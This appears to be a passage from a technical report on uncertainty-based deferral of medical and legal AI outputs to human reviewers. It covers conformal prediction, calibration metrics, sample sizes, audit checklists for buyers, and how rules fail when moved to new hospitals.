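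A method can also meet its target on average and still fail on a rare answer. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction on 15 public datasets, on subjects such as mammography, credit and truck repairs, with the aim that the prediction sets would contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time. In the rarer cases, they contained it only 30.5 percent of the time on average. In one dataset, 1.7 percent of trucks had a particular fault, and the sets contained the correct answer for only 0.8 percent of those trucks, but the method still met its overall target because it was right about the trucks without the fault.

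Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates a separate value for each correct answer, raised the average for the rarer cases to 92.2 percent. It also raised the share of cases deferred for review from 12.5 to 38.3 percent. The same trade-off should apply in a glaucoma clinic where 3 percent of eyes are diseased.

Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss the user chooses, rather than how often the set omits the correct answer. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024), the loss is the share of nodules in a lung scan that the model misses, so a target of 10 percent means the model misses at most 10 percent of a scan's nodules on average. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases the model answers and another to decide how many answers go in each set.

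A natural loss for a deferral rule is 1 when an error escapes review and 0 otherwise. The method adds up the losses on the n calibration cases, adds 1 for caution and divides by n + 1. It then picks the cut-off that lets the most outputs through without review while keeping this result within the target. This limits escaped errors as a share of all cases. If the target is 5 percent and half the outputs go through without review, the selective risk, which is the error rate among those outputs, can still be 10 percent.

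### How many labelled cases

With no escaped errors in 19 calibration cases, that calculation gives 1/20, so the average rate of escaped errors is at most 5 percent. This average is taken over possible draws of calibration cases as well as new cases, so a hospital that happens to draw 19 easy cases might end up with a much worse rule than another hospital. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts this guarantee with risk-controlling prediction sets, which keep the risk below the target with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, over the draw of calibration cases.

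The stronger promise takes more cases. If the true error rate is u, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Released outputs checked | Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 59 | 0 | just below 5% |
| 93 | 1 | just below 5% |
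| 124 | 2 | just below 5% |
| 299 | 0 | just below 1% |

These counts include only outputs that stand without human review, so a hospital has to label more cases than that. If a rule lets one output in seven stand, the hospital needs about 413 labelled cases to have 59 to check. To limit the share of diseased eyes that the rule lets through as healthy, it needs 59 diseased eyes, which means labelling almost 2,000 images if 3 percent of patients have glaucoma.

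The limits apply only to a cut-off chosen in advance. A hospital that tries 50 cut-offs on the same cases and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that did well only by chance. The hospital needs either a stricter limit for each cut-off or fresh cases for the final check.

### Human-rights cases, 2026

Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, applied these tools to 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to determine from the facts whether the court had found at least one violation. The court had found one in 89.8 percent of the cases, so always answering "violation" gives the same accuracy.

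One part of the study shows how a mismatched base rate can ruin calibration. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored each paragraph of a case for how strongly it suggested a violation. Saka then combined the scores with Bayes' rule, starting from the 89.8 percent base rate, or odds of about 9 to 1. The formula divides each paragraph's odds by the starting odds. A score of 70 percent gives odds of only 2.3 to 1, so the formula counts the paragraph as evidence against a violation, even though the language model's score indicated that it suggested one.

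In one case, an elderly man tried to establish that he was a child's father, and the national courts rejected his claim because he had filed it too late. Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 56 and 97 percent and put the overall probability of a violation at 70 percent. The formula combined the nine scores into 12 percent, although the court had found a violation. A plain average of the scores gives 79 percent.

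Across the balanced sample of 200 cases described earlier, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 16 to 46 percentage points for Opus and from 21 to 46 for GPT-5.5. This calculation also included a second way of combining evidence, which Saka found harmful and later dropped. The ranking suffered much less, with the AUC for Opus falling from 0.83 to 0.82. A quota would have worked almost as well after this change, but a cut-off based on costs would have been meaningless. Deliberately correcting probabilities for a new prevalence is a different operation, which is useful when the starting probabilities are sound.

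Saka then built a deferral rule with recalibrated scores and a separate cut-off for each answer. The goal was to let as many outputs stand as possible while keeping the upper limit on their error rate at 5 percent. Saka randomly split the 1,000 cases in half 200 times, each time setting the cut-offs on one half and testing them on the other. The scores in this test came from a simple classifier based on word counts, because the language models had scored only 200 cases.

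On average, the tuned rule let 14 percent of outputs stand, and 96.8 percent of those were right. Errors that escaped review made up 0.5 percent of all cases. An untuned conformal rule let 29 percent stand, and 85.9 percent of those were right, which is worse than always answering "violation". Saka reports that the tuned rule sent 96.3 percent of the model's errors to review. It sent 86 percent of all cases to review, so picking that many cases at random would have caught 86 percent of the errors.

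For the common answer, the error rate exceeded the 5 percent limit in only 1.5 percent of the splits, but for "no violation" it did so in 46 percent. Saka attributes this to the small number of "no violation" cases, about 50 in each half if they make up 10.2 percent of 500 cases. The smaller sample had only about 25 for setting the cut-off. Saka says that finding no errors among 25 would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 7 percent, but the correct figure is 11.3 percent.

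Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because a valid 95 percent limit should fail in at most 5 percent of splits, however few cases there are. With too few cases, the rule should release no outputs. Saka also reports the same 46 percent for the 200-case sample, so the larger set didn't help. One likely cause is that Saka searched many cut-offs and kept the most generous one that passed. Another is that each test half probably contained few released "no violation" outputs, so one or two errors could push the measured rate above 5 percent even if the true rate was lower.

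If an escaped error costs 20, a review costs 1, and reviewers are always right, handling 1,000 cases with the tuned rule costs about 950 (860 for reviews and 90 for four or five escaped errors). Sending every case to a lawyer costs 1,000, so the tuned rule saves about 5%.

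## Testing the rule before it is used

A fair test needs labelled cases that were not used to train the model or choose the cut-off. A site that had no labelled cases for calibration must either label a sample for the test or rely on the developer's results.

### The risk-coverage curve

The tester sorts the cases by uncertainty score and calculates the selective risk at every coverage, from releasing only the most certain output to releasing all of them. Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The table shows five points on the curve for an invented test in which the model made 100 errors on 1,000 eye images. In this example, the reviewer corrects every error she receives.

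| Images reviewed | Coverage | Escaped errors: the rule | Escaped errors: random deferral | Escaped errors: perfect deferral | Selective risk of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 100 | 90% | 65 | 90 | 0 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 80% | 40 | 80 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 70% | 28 | 70 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 500 | 50% | 15 | 50 | 0 | 3.0% |

Random deferral leaves the selective risk at 10 percent however many cases are reviewed, so a rule is useful only if it brings the risk below that. Perfect deferral would catch all the errors in the first 100 reviews. With the rule, a clinic that has time for 200 reviews should expect to miss 40 errors, half as many as with random deferral. Another 100 reviews would catch 12 more.

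The clinic then splits the 40 errors by the model's output. Suppose 740 of the 800 released outputs are "healthy", 16 of them wrongly, and 60 are "diseased", 24 of them wrongly. The error rate is about 2 percent for "healthy" outputs and 40 percent for "diseased" ones, compared with 5 percent overall. If 100 of the 1,000 images show disease, the rule releases 16 percent of those images as "healthy".

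It also repeats the count for each group of patients, using the same cut-off.

| Age | Images | Reviewed | Released | Escaped errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 700 | 110 | 590 | 18 | 3.1% |
| 60 and over | 300 | 90 | 210 | 22 | 10.5% |

Here the rule sends older patients' images to review nearly twice as often as younger patients', but the outputs it releases for older patients are still wrong more than three times as often. A model that checks for several conditions needs a separate count for each.

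### Two summary numbers

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses calibration into one number. The tester sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences in proportion to the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total. For the ten images at the start of this report, score A is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. Score B puts all ten outputs between 90 and 100 percent, with an average confidence of 96.3 percent and an accuracy of 70 percent, so its ECE is 26.3 percentage points.

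The area under the risk-coverage curve is the selective risk averaged over all coverages. With score B, the first seven outputs released are right and the last three are wrong, so the risk stays at zero and then rises to 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10. The average over the ten coverages is 6.5 percent, the lowest possible with three errors in ten. Score A has ties, and averaging over the possible orders gives 23.5 percent, compared with 30 percent for random deferral. Score B is therefore better by area, although A has the better ECE, and the area is the right measure for deferral.

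ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. If a bin at 90 percent confidence contains equal numbers of younger and older patients, and the model is right for 98 percent of the younger patients and 82 percent of the older ones, its average accuracy is 90 percent and the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

The area also gives a missed disease and a false alarm equal weight, and it includes coverages that a clinic will never use. A clinic that can review only a fifth of its images must leave the other 80 percent to the model, so a rule that does well at 30 percent coverage doesn't help it. The area is small whenever errors are rare. If 1 percent of patients have a condition, a model that answers "no" for everyone has an area of 1 percent without ranking the patients at all.

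### Where the gap to perfect deferral comes from

Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap between a real rule and a perfect one into five parts: noise in the cases themselves, the limits of the model, ranking errors, chance variation in the test sample, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

Suppose half of a clinic's images are clear and half are blurred, and the model is right on 98 percent of the clear ones and 70 percent of the blurred ones. The clinic releases half its images, and four in five of these are clear. Accuracy on the released images is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 70 = 92.4 percent, or 7.6 points short of the 100 percent that perfect deferral would reach. Releasing only clear images would give 98 percent, so ranking errors account for 5.6 points. If the best possible model would be right on 99 percent of the clear images, the model's limits account for 1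 point and noise for the last one. (This example measures the model's limits by its shortfall from the best possible model. The formula in the paper is looser and does not give zero even for that model.)

Recalibration that preserves the order of the uncertainty scores does not reduce the 7.6-point gap. Rabanser and Papernot also tested temperature scaling on everyday photographs in 100 classes, where it can change the order slightly. It lowered the ECE of three networks but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most. Histogram binning, another common correction, replaces all scores in a range with one value, which creates ties and can make deferral worse.

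Each part of the gap has a different remedy. A larger model can reduce the part due to the model's limits. Quadrupling the number of test cases halves the chance variation. To check whether the ranking can improve, a developer can train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the first model's internal features. If the second model predicts those errors better than the first model's confidence does, the confidence is leaving out useful information. The experiments used mainly artificial data and photographs, and the theory treats all errors as equally harmful.

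### Intensive care, 2026

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested deferral separately for 25 conditions. It used intensive-care records and chest X-rays from one US medical centre, with about 7,800 cases for training. One model used only the records, another only the X-rays, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two. Each model gave the probability that a patient had each condition.

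The uncertainty score was entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50 percent. The team deferred more and more patients, calculated the AUC for those who remained, and averaged it over the cut-offs. If deferral removes the hard cases, this selective AUC should be higher than the AUC for all patients. It was lower on average for all five standard models.

| Model | AUC, all patients | Selective AUC | ECE (points) |
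|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4 |
| MeTra | 0.707 | 0.661 | 2.3 |
| DrFuse | 0.726 | 0.677 | 2.5 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0 |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9 |

The rarity of the condition explains the results better than the combination of records and X-rays, which the paper's introduction gives as the cause. The combined models had higher selective AUCs than the other two. With MedFuse, the selective AUC was higher than the ordinary one for all nine conditions that more than 23 percent of patients had. Among the 16 rarer conditions, this was true only of conduction disorders of the heart, the condition that the X-ray model detected best. For acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke, which 8 percent of patients had, the ordinary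 AUC was 0.856 and the selective AUC was 0.560, not far above chance.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute such failures to severe miscalibration that does not show up in the overall expected calibration error (ECE). For heart attacks, MedFuse had an ECE of 0.8 percentage points across all patients but 87 points among those who had a heart attack. The second figure suggests that the model gave these patients an average probability of about 13 percent and labelled nearly all of them "no".

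But a perfectly calibrated model can produce figures like these. Suppose that 85 of 1,000 patients have had a heart attack. The model gives 100 patients a 40 percent probability of having had one, and 40 of them have. It gives the other 900 a 5 percent probability, and 45 of them have. The model outputs "no" for every patient, and its overall ECE is 0. For the 85 patients who have had a heart attack, "no" is wrong, but the model's average confidence in it is 79 percent, so the ECE for this group is 79 points.

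Deferral also works in this example, where sending the 100 most uncertain patients to a doctor cuts the error rate from 8.5 to 5 percent. But the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, because everyone who remains has the same predicted risk. A lower selective AUC therefore doesn't prove that the rule misses more errors, but here it means the model can't help find the 45 patients the rule still misses. Lechuga López and colleagues evaluated deferral by AUC and a related measure rather than by error rates, so it is unclear how many errors their rule would have caught.

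The paper's training change gave more weight to mistakes on patients with a rare condition. With it, MedFuse's selective AUC was higher than its ordinary AUC for 21 conditions, up from 10. For acute cerebrovascular disease, the selective AUC rose from 0.560 to 0.872. For heart attacks, ECE fell from 87 to 12 points among patients who had one but rose from 0.8 to 9.6 points overall. The paper describes the average gains in selective AUC as small and rarely significant, but they appeared in all three combined models.

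Giving extra weight to patients with a condition can improve deferral while making calibration worse, because it raises all the predicted risks. Counting these patients ten times as much multiplies the predicted odds by about ten. Three patients with true risks of 2, 10 and 50 percent then get predictions of about 17, 53 and 91 percent. All three are too high, so the ECE gets worse. Before the change, the prediction for the patient with a 50 percent risk was the most uncertain, so that patient went to a doctor first. Afterwards, the patient with a 10 percent risk goes first, and the model decides the other two cases, with a fairly confident "no" and a confident "yes". Those two patients are easier to tell apart, which raises the selective AUC.

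The order of the patients by risk stays the same, but their order by uncertainty changes. Temperature scaling cannot change the order by uncertainty when there are only two possible answers, so it left the selective AUC at 0.705. Because of the extra weight, the rule also now releases a confident false alarm for each of the patients like the third one who don't have the condition, which is half of them.

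The study also shows how much ECE depends on the number of bins. For MedFuse, ECE was 1.9 points with 5 bins and 3.3 with 50, so a buyer can't compare two vendors' figures unless both vendors used the same bins.

### Court cases, 2025

In *Fairness Beyond Performance*, Santosh and Chowdhury (2025) compared groups within four collections of court cases, from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts. Small BERT-type models classified cases by, for example, the articles violated or the severity of the sentence, and the highest class probability was used as the confidence. The table shows how often a wrong output had higher confidence than a right one, where 0 percent is perfect and 50 percent is random.

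| Court | Group | Share of training cases | Wrong output ranked as more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | cases against Central and Eastern European states | 80% | 10% |
| European | cases against other European states | 20% | 28% |
| Swiss | civil law | 20% | 18% |
| Swiss | public law | 31% | 33% |
| Chinese | male defendants | 92% | 31% |
| Chinese | female defendants | 8% | 30% |

A deferral rule would protect the first group of European cases much better than the second. A shortage of training cases might explain that difference, but it doesn't explain the Swiss difference, because public law was the largest of the four areas. Further training on legal texts from the same courts helped most groups. With a general-purpose model, the figure for Swiss public law was 42 percent, close to random.

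Santosh and Chowdhury also report areas under the risk-coverage curve, including 1,887 for Chinese men and 151 for Chinese women, and conclude that the model's confidence was poorly calibrated for men. But these areas are too large to be average error rates, which cannot exceed 100 percent. They seem to grow with the size of the group, since the area for men is about twelve times the area for women and the training data contained about twelve times as many men. The ranking measure is therefore the safer comparison.

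The team then tried six methods of reducing bias, most of which aim to make a model perform equally well for every group. With ten ways of grouping the cases, that made 60 comparisons with ordinary training. Differences between groups in the area widened in 53 of them, though group size affects this result too. Differences in ranking, the safer measure, widened in 32 and narrowed in 28, so by that measure the methods made deferral less equal only slightly more often than they made it more equal.

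Equal performance and equal deferral can conflict. In the European cases, drawing equal numbers from each group during training cut the gap between men and women in F1, a measure of classification quality, from 3.1 to 0.5 points, but the gap in ranking grew from 2.1 to 3.0 points. A gap can also narrow while average performance worsens. One method slightly reduced the differences between areas of Swiss law, but the average share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 23 to 38 percent. An auditor therefore needs the result for each group as well as the difference between groups.

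### Missed patients per 1,000 cleared

Percentages are hard to interpret when the event is rare. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, used clinical notes to predict which patients would die within seven days of leaving hospital. In their data, 0.88 percent did. They plotted missed deaths per 1,000 patients cleared without review against the share of patients cleared.

For example, suppose 88 of 10,000 patients die, and a rule clears 6,000 of the 10,000, including 12 of those who die. The rule has missed 2 deaths per 1,000 patients cleared, compared with an expected 8.8 if the hospital had cleared 6,000 patients at random. It has also missed 14 percent of all deaths. The hospital needs both numbers, because a rule that clears very few patients can miss a small share of all deaths even when the death rate among the patients it clears is high.

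Wang and colleagues report a figure of the second kind, the false reassurance rate, which is the share of patients who die even though their uncertainty and predicted risk are both below 0.1. Their uncertainty score is entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. When predicted risk is low, an entropy below 0.1 means a risk below about 1.3 percent, so the condition is stricter than the 0.1 risk threshold suggests.

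CURA trains several small classifiers on top of one language model and adds two terms to the loss. One raises the uncertainty for patients the model tends to get wrong, and the other pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among patients with similar notes. Whatever share of patients was cleared, CURA usually missed fewer deaths than ordinary training, dropout or an ensemble. It also had the lowest false reassurance rate on four of five prediction tasks. All the data came from past records at a single centre.

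CURA cut the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.008 to 0.002. The ordinary model was barely better than predicting survival for everyone and deferring patients at random, which would give an area of 0.0088. CURA also lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), from 0.032 to 0.015. But its probabilities were still poor, since predicting a 0.88 percent risk of death for every patient would give 0.0087. One likely reason is that the training loss gave extra weight to deaths, which inflates the predicted risks, as in the intensive-care study. A hospital could use these scores to defer a fixed share of patients, but it shouldn't use them in the cost rule.

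### What a buyer should ask for

A seller can make almost any rule look good by choosing which number to report. The table lists what a buyer or auditor should request and what should make them suspicious.

| Evidence | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The cut-off and the date when the seller fixed it | The seller chose it after seeing the test results |
| Missed cases and false alarms at the buyer's planned workload, as counts | "Catches 85 percent of errors", when half the cases went to review |
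| The same counts under random deferral | The seller compares the rule only with no deferral |
| Results for each condition and group, with the number of cases | An average over 25 conditions |
| ECE, with the number of bins | The seller offers a low ECE as proof that deferral works |
| The source of the correct answers | Reviewers saw the model's output before they labelled the case |
| Results from a site that supplied no training data | All the test cases came from the developer's own hospital |

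It is even better if the seller shares the test file itself, with names removed and with each row giving the model's output, the correct answer, the uncertainty score and the patient's or litigant's group. An auditor can then use a spreadsheet to draw the curves and count the errors that escape review at whatever workload the buyer can support. If privacy law prevents the seller from sharing the file, the auditor can send the seller a short script to run and ask for only the resulting counts.

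## When the rule meets another hospital

Developers rarely test a model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 40 of 213 studies used an outside dataset, and few of those 40 drew on several hospitals. When researchers run such tests, accuracy usually falls. All six radiology models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) did worse on outside data, often mainly because of more false alarms. A deferral rule could make up for this by sending the extra errors to a reviewer, but whether it does depends on what has changed between the hospitals.

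### What differs between hospitals

A different camera or scanner changes the uncertainty score. Suppose a new retinal camera takes redder pictures, which adds 3 to the gap (the "diseased" logit minus the "healthy" logit) on every image. An ordinary healthy eye that had a gap of −3 with the old camera (a 5 percent probability of disease) now has a gap of 0 (50 percent) and goes to a doctor. A less typical healthy eye that had a gap of 0 now has a gap of 3, so the model labels it diseased with 95 percent confidence and no doctor sees it. Subtracting 3 from every gap would correct the scores, but someone would have to know the size of the change.

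A different mix of patients can change the reviewers' workload even if every score is still correct. If cataracts blur 10 percent of photographs at one clinic and 40 percent at another, the old cut-off rightly sends more images to reviewers at the second clinic. The new patients may also be unlike any in the training data. The radiology review describes a fracture model trained on younger patients that gave many more false alarms when Harper and colleagues applied it to older ones.

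Test-ordering habits affect models that read patient records. If doctors at one hospital measure blood lactate only when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a model can learn to treat the presence of a lactate result as a sign of sepsis, whatever its value. At a hospital that measures lactate in everyone, many patients will then look septic to the model. Missing results can instead make patients look healthy, because developers often fill the gaps with average values. The model can then confidently classify a patient as healthy when few tests were done.

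Coding habits change which outputs count as errors. One hospital may record a faint shadow on an X-ray as pneumonia, while another records the same shadow as nothing. The model's score for that X-ray is the same at both, but a cut-off that kept errors to 5 percent under one hospital's coding may not do so under the other's.

If the disease is more or less common at the new hospital, the score for a given image also stays the same, but the cut-off will be wrong by an amount that the hospital can calculate, as shown below.

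### Confident errors and uniform uncertainty

The table compares the eye clinic from the previous section, which reviewed 200 of 1,000 images, with two invented hospitals that adopted its model and cut-off.

| Site | Reviewed | Released | Escaped errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clinic | 200 | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Hospital with confident errors | 180 | 820 | 123 | 15% |
| Hospital with uniformly high uncertainty | 850 | 150 | 6 | 4% |

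If the model is confident when it is wrong, the reviewers' workload looks normal, and the staff have no reason to suspect that three times as many errors escape. If the model is unsure about most images, few errors escape, but the rule saves little work, and the staff notice this at once. A fixed quota would hide this second problem, because the hospital would still review 200 images while releasing another 650 that the model was unsure about. Nobody has reported whether the glaucoma networks that failed on images from a new camera were confident in their errors or unsure throughout.

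*Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* (Aydoğan and Cantürk, 2026) illustrates how little deferral can help when uncertainty is uniformly high, although it studies muscle signals rather than hospitals. Aydoğan and Cantürk trained networks to recognise five hand positions from one electrode on the forearm, as a cheap prosthetic hand might. They then repeated the procedure, including the training, on a second dataset of 40 people with a different electrode position. There, the average uncertainty was about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network reaches that level when, for example, it gives one position a probability of 42 percent and the other four 14.5 percent each. Withholding the less certain half of each person's signals raised accuracy only from 34 to 37 percent. Because Aydoğan and Cantürk retrained the networks, the study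 doesn't show what happens when a finished rule is moved to a new setting.

Their first dataset is closer to a change of hospital, because they tested each person's signals with a network trained only on other people's. They set the cut-off at the median confidence on the training signals, so half of the outputs should have been accepted without review. For new people, only 27.5 percent were, although 92 percent of those were correct. Part of that shortfall probably comes from setting the cut-off on training signals, and out-of-fold scores would have been fairer.

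The first dataset also shows how one easy category can make a deferral rule look better than it is. When the rule kept half of each person's signals, accuracy rose from 51 to 68 percent. But it kept nearly all the signals from resting hands, which are easy to recognise. Among the other four positions, accuracy on the signals it kept was only 46.5 percent. A screening clinic should check whether the cases its rule releases are mostly obviously healthy eyes.

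Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, found a similar surge in reviews of medical images. Their rule uses five networks and a calibration set to recommend a biopsy, suggest that none is needed, or send the image to a radiologist. On a second public dataset, AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79, expected calibration error rose from 1.4 to 19 percentage points, and the rule sent 83.7 percent of images to radiologists. The headline figure on the home dataset was 31 percent, but part of the increase came from a change in the rule's target. The home version aimed to let 80 percent of images past a check on whether the five networks agreed, while the version applied to the second dataset aimed for 50 percent.

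### When more patients are ill

Suppose a rule clears patients whose estimated risk is below 2 percent, and the model learned its probabilities at a hospital where 10 percent of patients are ill. Another hospital, where 30 percent are ill, takes over the model. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with record x is ill are

P(ill | x) / P(well | x) = [P(x | ill) / P(x | well)] × [P(ill) / P(well)].

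The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the record is of ill patients than of well ones. If it is the same at both hospitals, only the second factor changes, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the old prevalence and π′ the new one. Here the multiplier is (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or 3.86. A risk of 2 percent is odds of 0.0204, which become 0.0787, or a risk of 7.3 percent. To keep clearing only patients whose real risk is below 2 percent, the new hospital has to lower the cut-off on the uncorrected scores to 0.53 percent.

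The correction is valid if three conditions hold. First, the original probabilities were calibrated at the first hospital. Second, ill patients' records have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do well patients' records. Third, the prevalence at the new hospital is known, though a hospital without labels has to estimate it. The second condition fails if the new hospital treats more advanced disease or uses a different scanner.

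If a rule is not corrected for a hospital where more patients are ill, more of the patients it clears will be ill too. Suppose the rule at the first hospital clears 5 of 100 ill patients and 600 of 900 well ones, so 0.8 percent of the patients it clears are ill. At a second hospital with 300 ill and 700 well patients, the same rates would clear 15 and 467, and 3.1 percent of those would be ill. Sadib and colleagues did this calculation for their thyroid rule. As the assumed share of cancers rose from 5 to 70 percent, the share of missed cancers among the "no biopsy" suggestions rose from 0.05 to about 2 percent, while the share of benign nodules among the biopsy recommendations fell from 71 to 5 percent. The share of ill patients at the test site can therefore make one of a rule's outputs look excellent and the other poor.

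A hospital with a fixed review quota also needs the correction, because it can change which cases are most uncertain. For example, if two patients have estimated risks of 20 and 50 percent before correction, the second is the more uncertain case. After correction, their risks are 49 and 79 percent, so the first is more uncertain and should go to the reviewer.

Even so, correct average risks don't make a rule safe. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a model that predicts death from lung cancer within two years to a second group of patients with a lower death rate, in which 28 of 123 died. They shifted all the log-odds by the same amount so that the average predicted risk matched the observed death rate in 31 of these patients. Under the conditions above, this gives the same correction as the formula.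 They used another 31 patients to set a conformal cut-off with a 90 percent target, tested the rule on the remaining 61, and repeated this for 200 random divisions of the patients.

The correction reduced the share of patients sent to review from 100 percent to 42.5 percent, but 39 percent of the patients who died were among those the rule left unreviewed. The prediction sets still contained the correct answer for 91 percent of all patients, so the usual check did not reveal this problem. The ranking was still better than random selection, which would have left 57.5 percent of the patients who died unreviewed for the same number of reviews.

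The single cut-off for both outcomes caused much of this, as it did with the rare truck fault described earlier. With a separate cut-off for each outcome, the rule released only 1.7 percent of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6 percent of all patients to review. A 90 percent target requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, and a set of 31 patients contained only about seven on average. For a second model, which used measurements from scans, the correction changed almost nothing. With or without it, the rule released 41 percent of the patients who died.

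### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays, 2023

In the retinopathy benchmark from the start of this report, referral failed for most methods when the photographs came from another country. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) used the same data to investigate why in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*. They trained their networks on 35,126 photographs taken in the United States and tested them on 2,929 from India, where the cameras, the patients and the proportion with disease all differed. They used entropy as the uncertainty score.

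Without referral, an ordinary network separated diseased from healthy Indian eyes with an AUC of 0.94. AUC fell to 0.91 among the images left after referring the most uncertain 50 percent, and to 0.82 after referring 70 percent. On American photographs, AUC rose with referral, as it should. Accuracy on the Indian images also dipped at high referral rates, but less sharply. Accuracy averaged 90 percent over all referral rates, compared with 86 percent without referral, so referral still removed some errors. The drop in AUC probably exaggerates the failure here, because AUC among the remaining cases can fall even when deferral works, as the heart attack example in the previous section showed.

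The failure was still real, and false alarms caused it. When the network missed disease, it was usually uncertain, so referral caught the error. But it labelled some healthy Indian eyes "diseased" with more confidence than it had in any of its correct "healthy" outputs. If the camera added 3 to every logit gap, it would produce this pattern. As the referral rate rises, doctors receive more of the correct "healthy" outputs while the confident false alarms remain unreviewed.

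The simplest remedy, split referral, ranks the "healthy" and "diseased" outputs separately by uncertainty and refers the same share of each. Suppose a network labels 600 eyes "healthy" and 400 "diseased", and 18 of the "healthy" labels and 100 of the "diseased" labels are wrong. Suppose also that the network is more confident about every "diseased" output than about most of the "healthy" ones.

| Referral | "Healthy" outputs kept | "Diseased" outputs kept | Errors kept | Error rate |
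|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 118 | 11.8% |
| Most uncertain half | 100 | 400 | 101 | 20.2% |
| Most uncertain half of each output | 300 | 200 | 34 | 6.8% |

Ordinary referral makes the error rate worse because it removes the outputs that were mostly right. Srivastava and colleagues prove that split referral always improves accuracy as the referral rate rises, provided that cases with a higher predicted probability of disease still have the disease more often at the new site, even if the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. Accuracy improves because the more confident cases within each output are right more often, and the proportions of the two outputs stay fixed.

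The other successful remedy, adversarial training, changes the network itself. While the main network learns to classify labelled images from the home site, a second, small network learns to predict from the main network's features which site an image came from. The main network is also trained to make this prediction impossible, which pushes it to ignore differences between the sites, such as camera tint. The method needs images from the new site but not their labels, and 733 were available from India.

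The researchers also trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from one collection and tested them on 22,325 from another, for five conditions. The table shows performance on the new images, averaged over referral rates from 0 to 95 percent.

| Method | Retina: AUC | Retina: accuracy | X-ray: AUC | X-ray: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.868 | 91.7% | 0.836 | 75.4% |
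| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.870 | 93.0% | 0.827 | 73.5% |
| Split referral | 0.964 | 94.4% | 0.880 | 84.4% |
| Adversarial training | 0.979 | 96.0% | 0.882 | 84.6% |

Split referral gave most of the improvement that adversarial training did, and a hospital can apply it to a single finished model without labels. It also barely lowered performance on the American photographs, where adversarial training reduced the average AUC from 0.931 to 0.900. For two of the five chest conditions, neither remedy clearly beat the other methods. Another popular approach, which first trains the network to recognise altered copies of the same unlabelled image, made retinal referral worse. It made the features of the two countries' images differ more, probably because contrast and resolution make images easy to tell apart.

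Later work supports the warning. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested several kinds of covariate shift, using data that included pathology images from a different hospital system, and found that deferral fell further short of a perfect ranking as the shift grew. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested a network on the Indian photographs and then on another collection. On the Indian photographs, deferring 20 percent left no missed cases. On the new collection, the network missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes, and deferring 20 percent by entropy still left 519 missed, compared with about 493 if the same share had been deferred at random.

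In Mardhani's result, the confident errors were mostly missed disease rather than false alarms, so a hospital can't assume it knows which output will go wrong. The score came from an SNGP-style last layer, a design meant to recognise unfamiliar images. The network's AUC on the new collection was only 0.58, which limited how much any referral method could help. When Mardhani trained a different last layer on labelled images from the new collection, deferring 20 percent cut missed cases from 129 to 72, so the underlying image features were still usable.

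### Endoscopy, 2026

The way a developer splits the data can hide these problems. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained networks to find abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. With a random split of 6,746 images, AUC was 0.994. When the networks were trained only on images of the most common resolution and tested on the rest, AUC was 0.723.

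The worse result can't be attributed to resolution alone, because the second experiment had only 837 images for training and validation, far fewer than the first, and resolution may correlate with the type of device or the part of the body. The experiment also didn't test the model at several hospitals. Still, a buyer who saw only the results from the random split would have expected a nearly perfect model.

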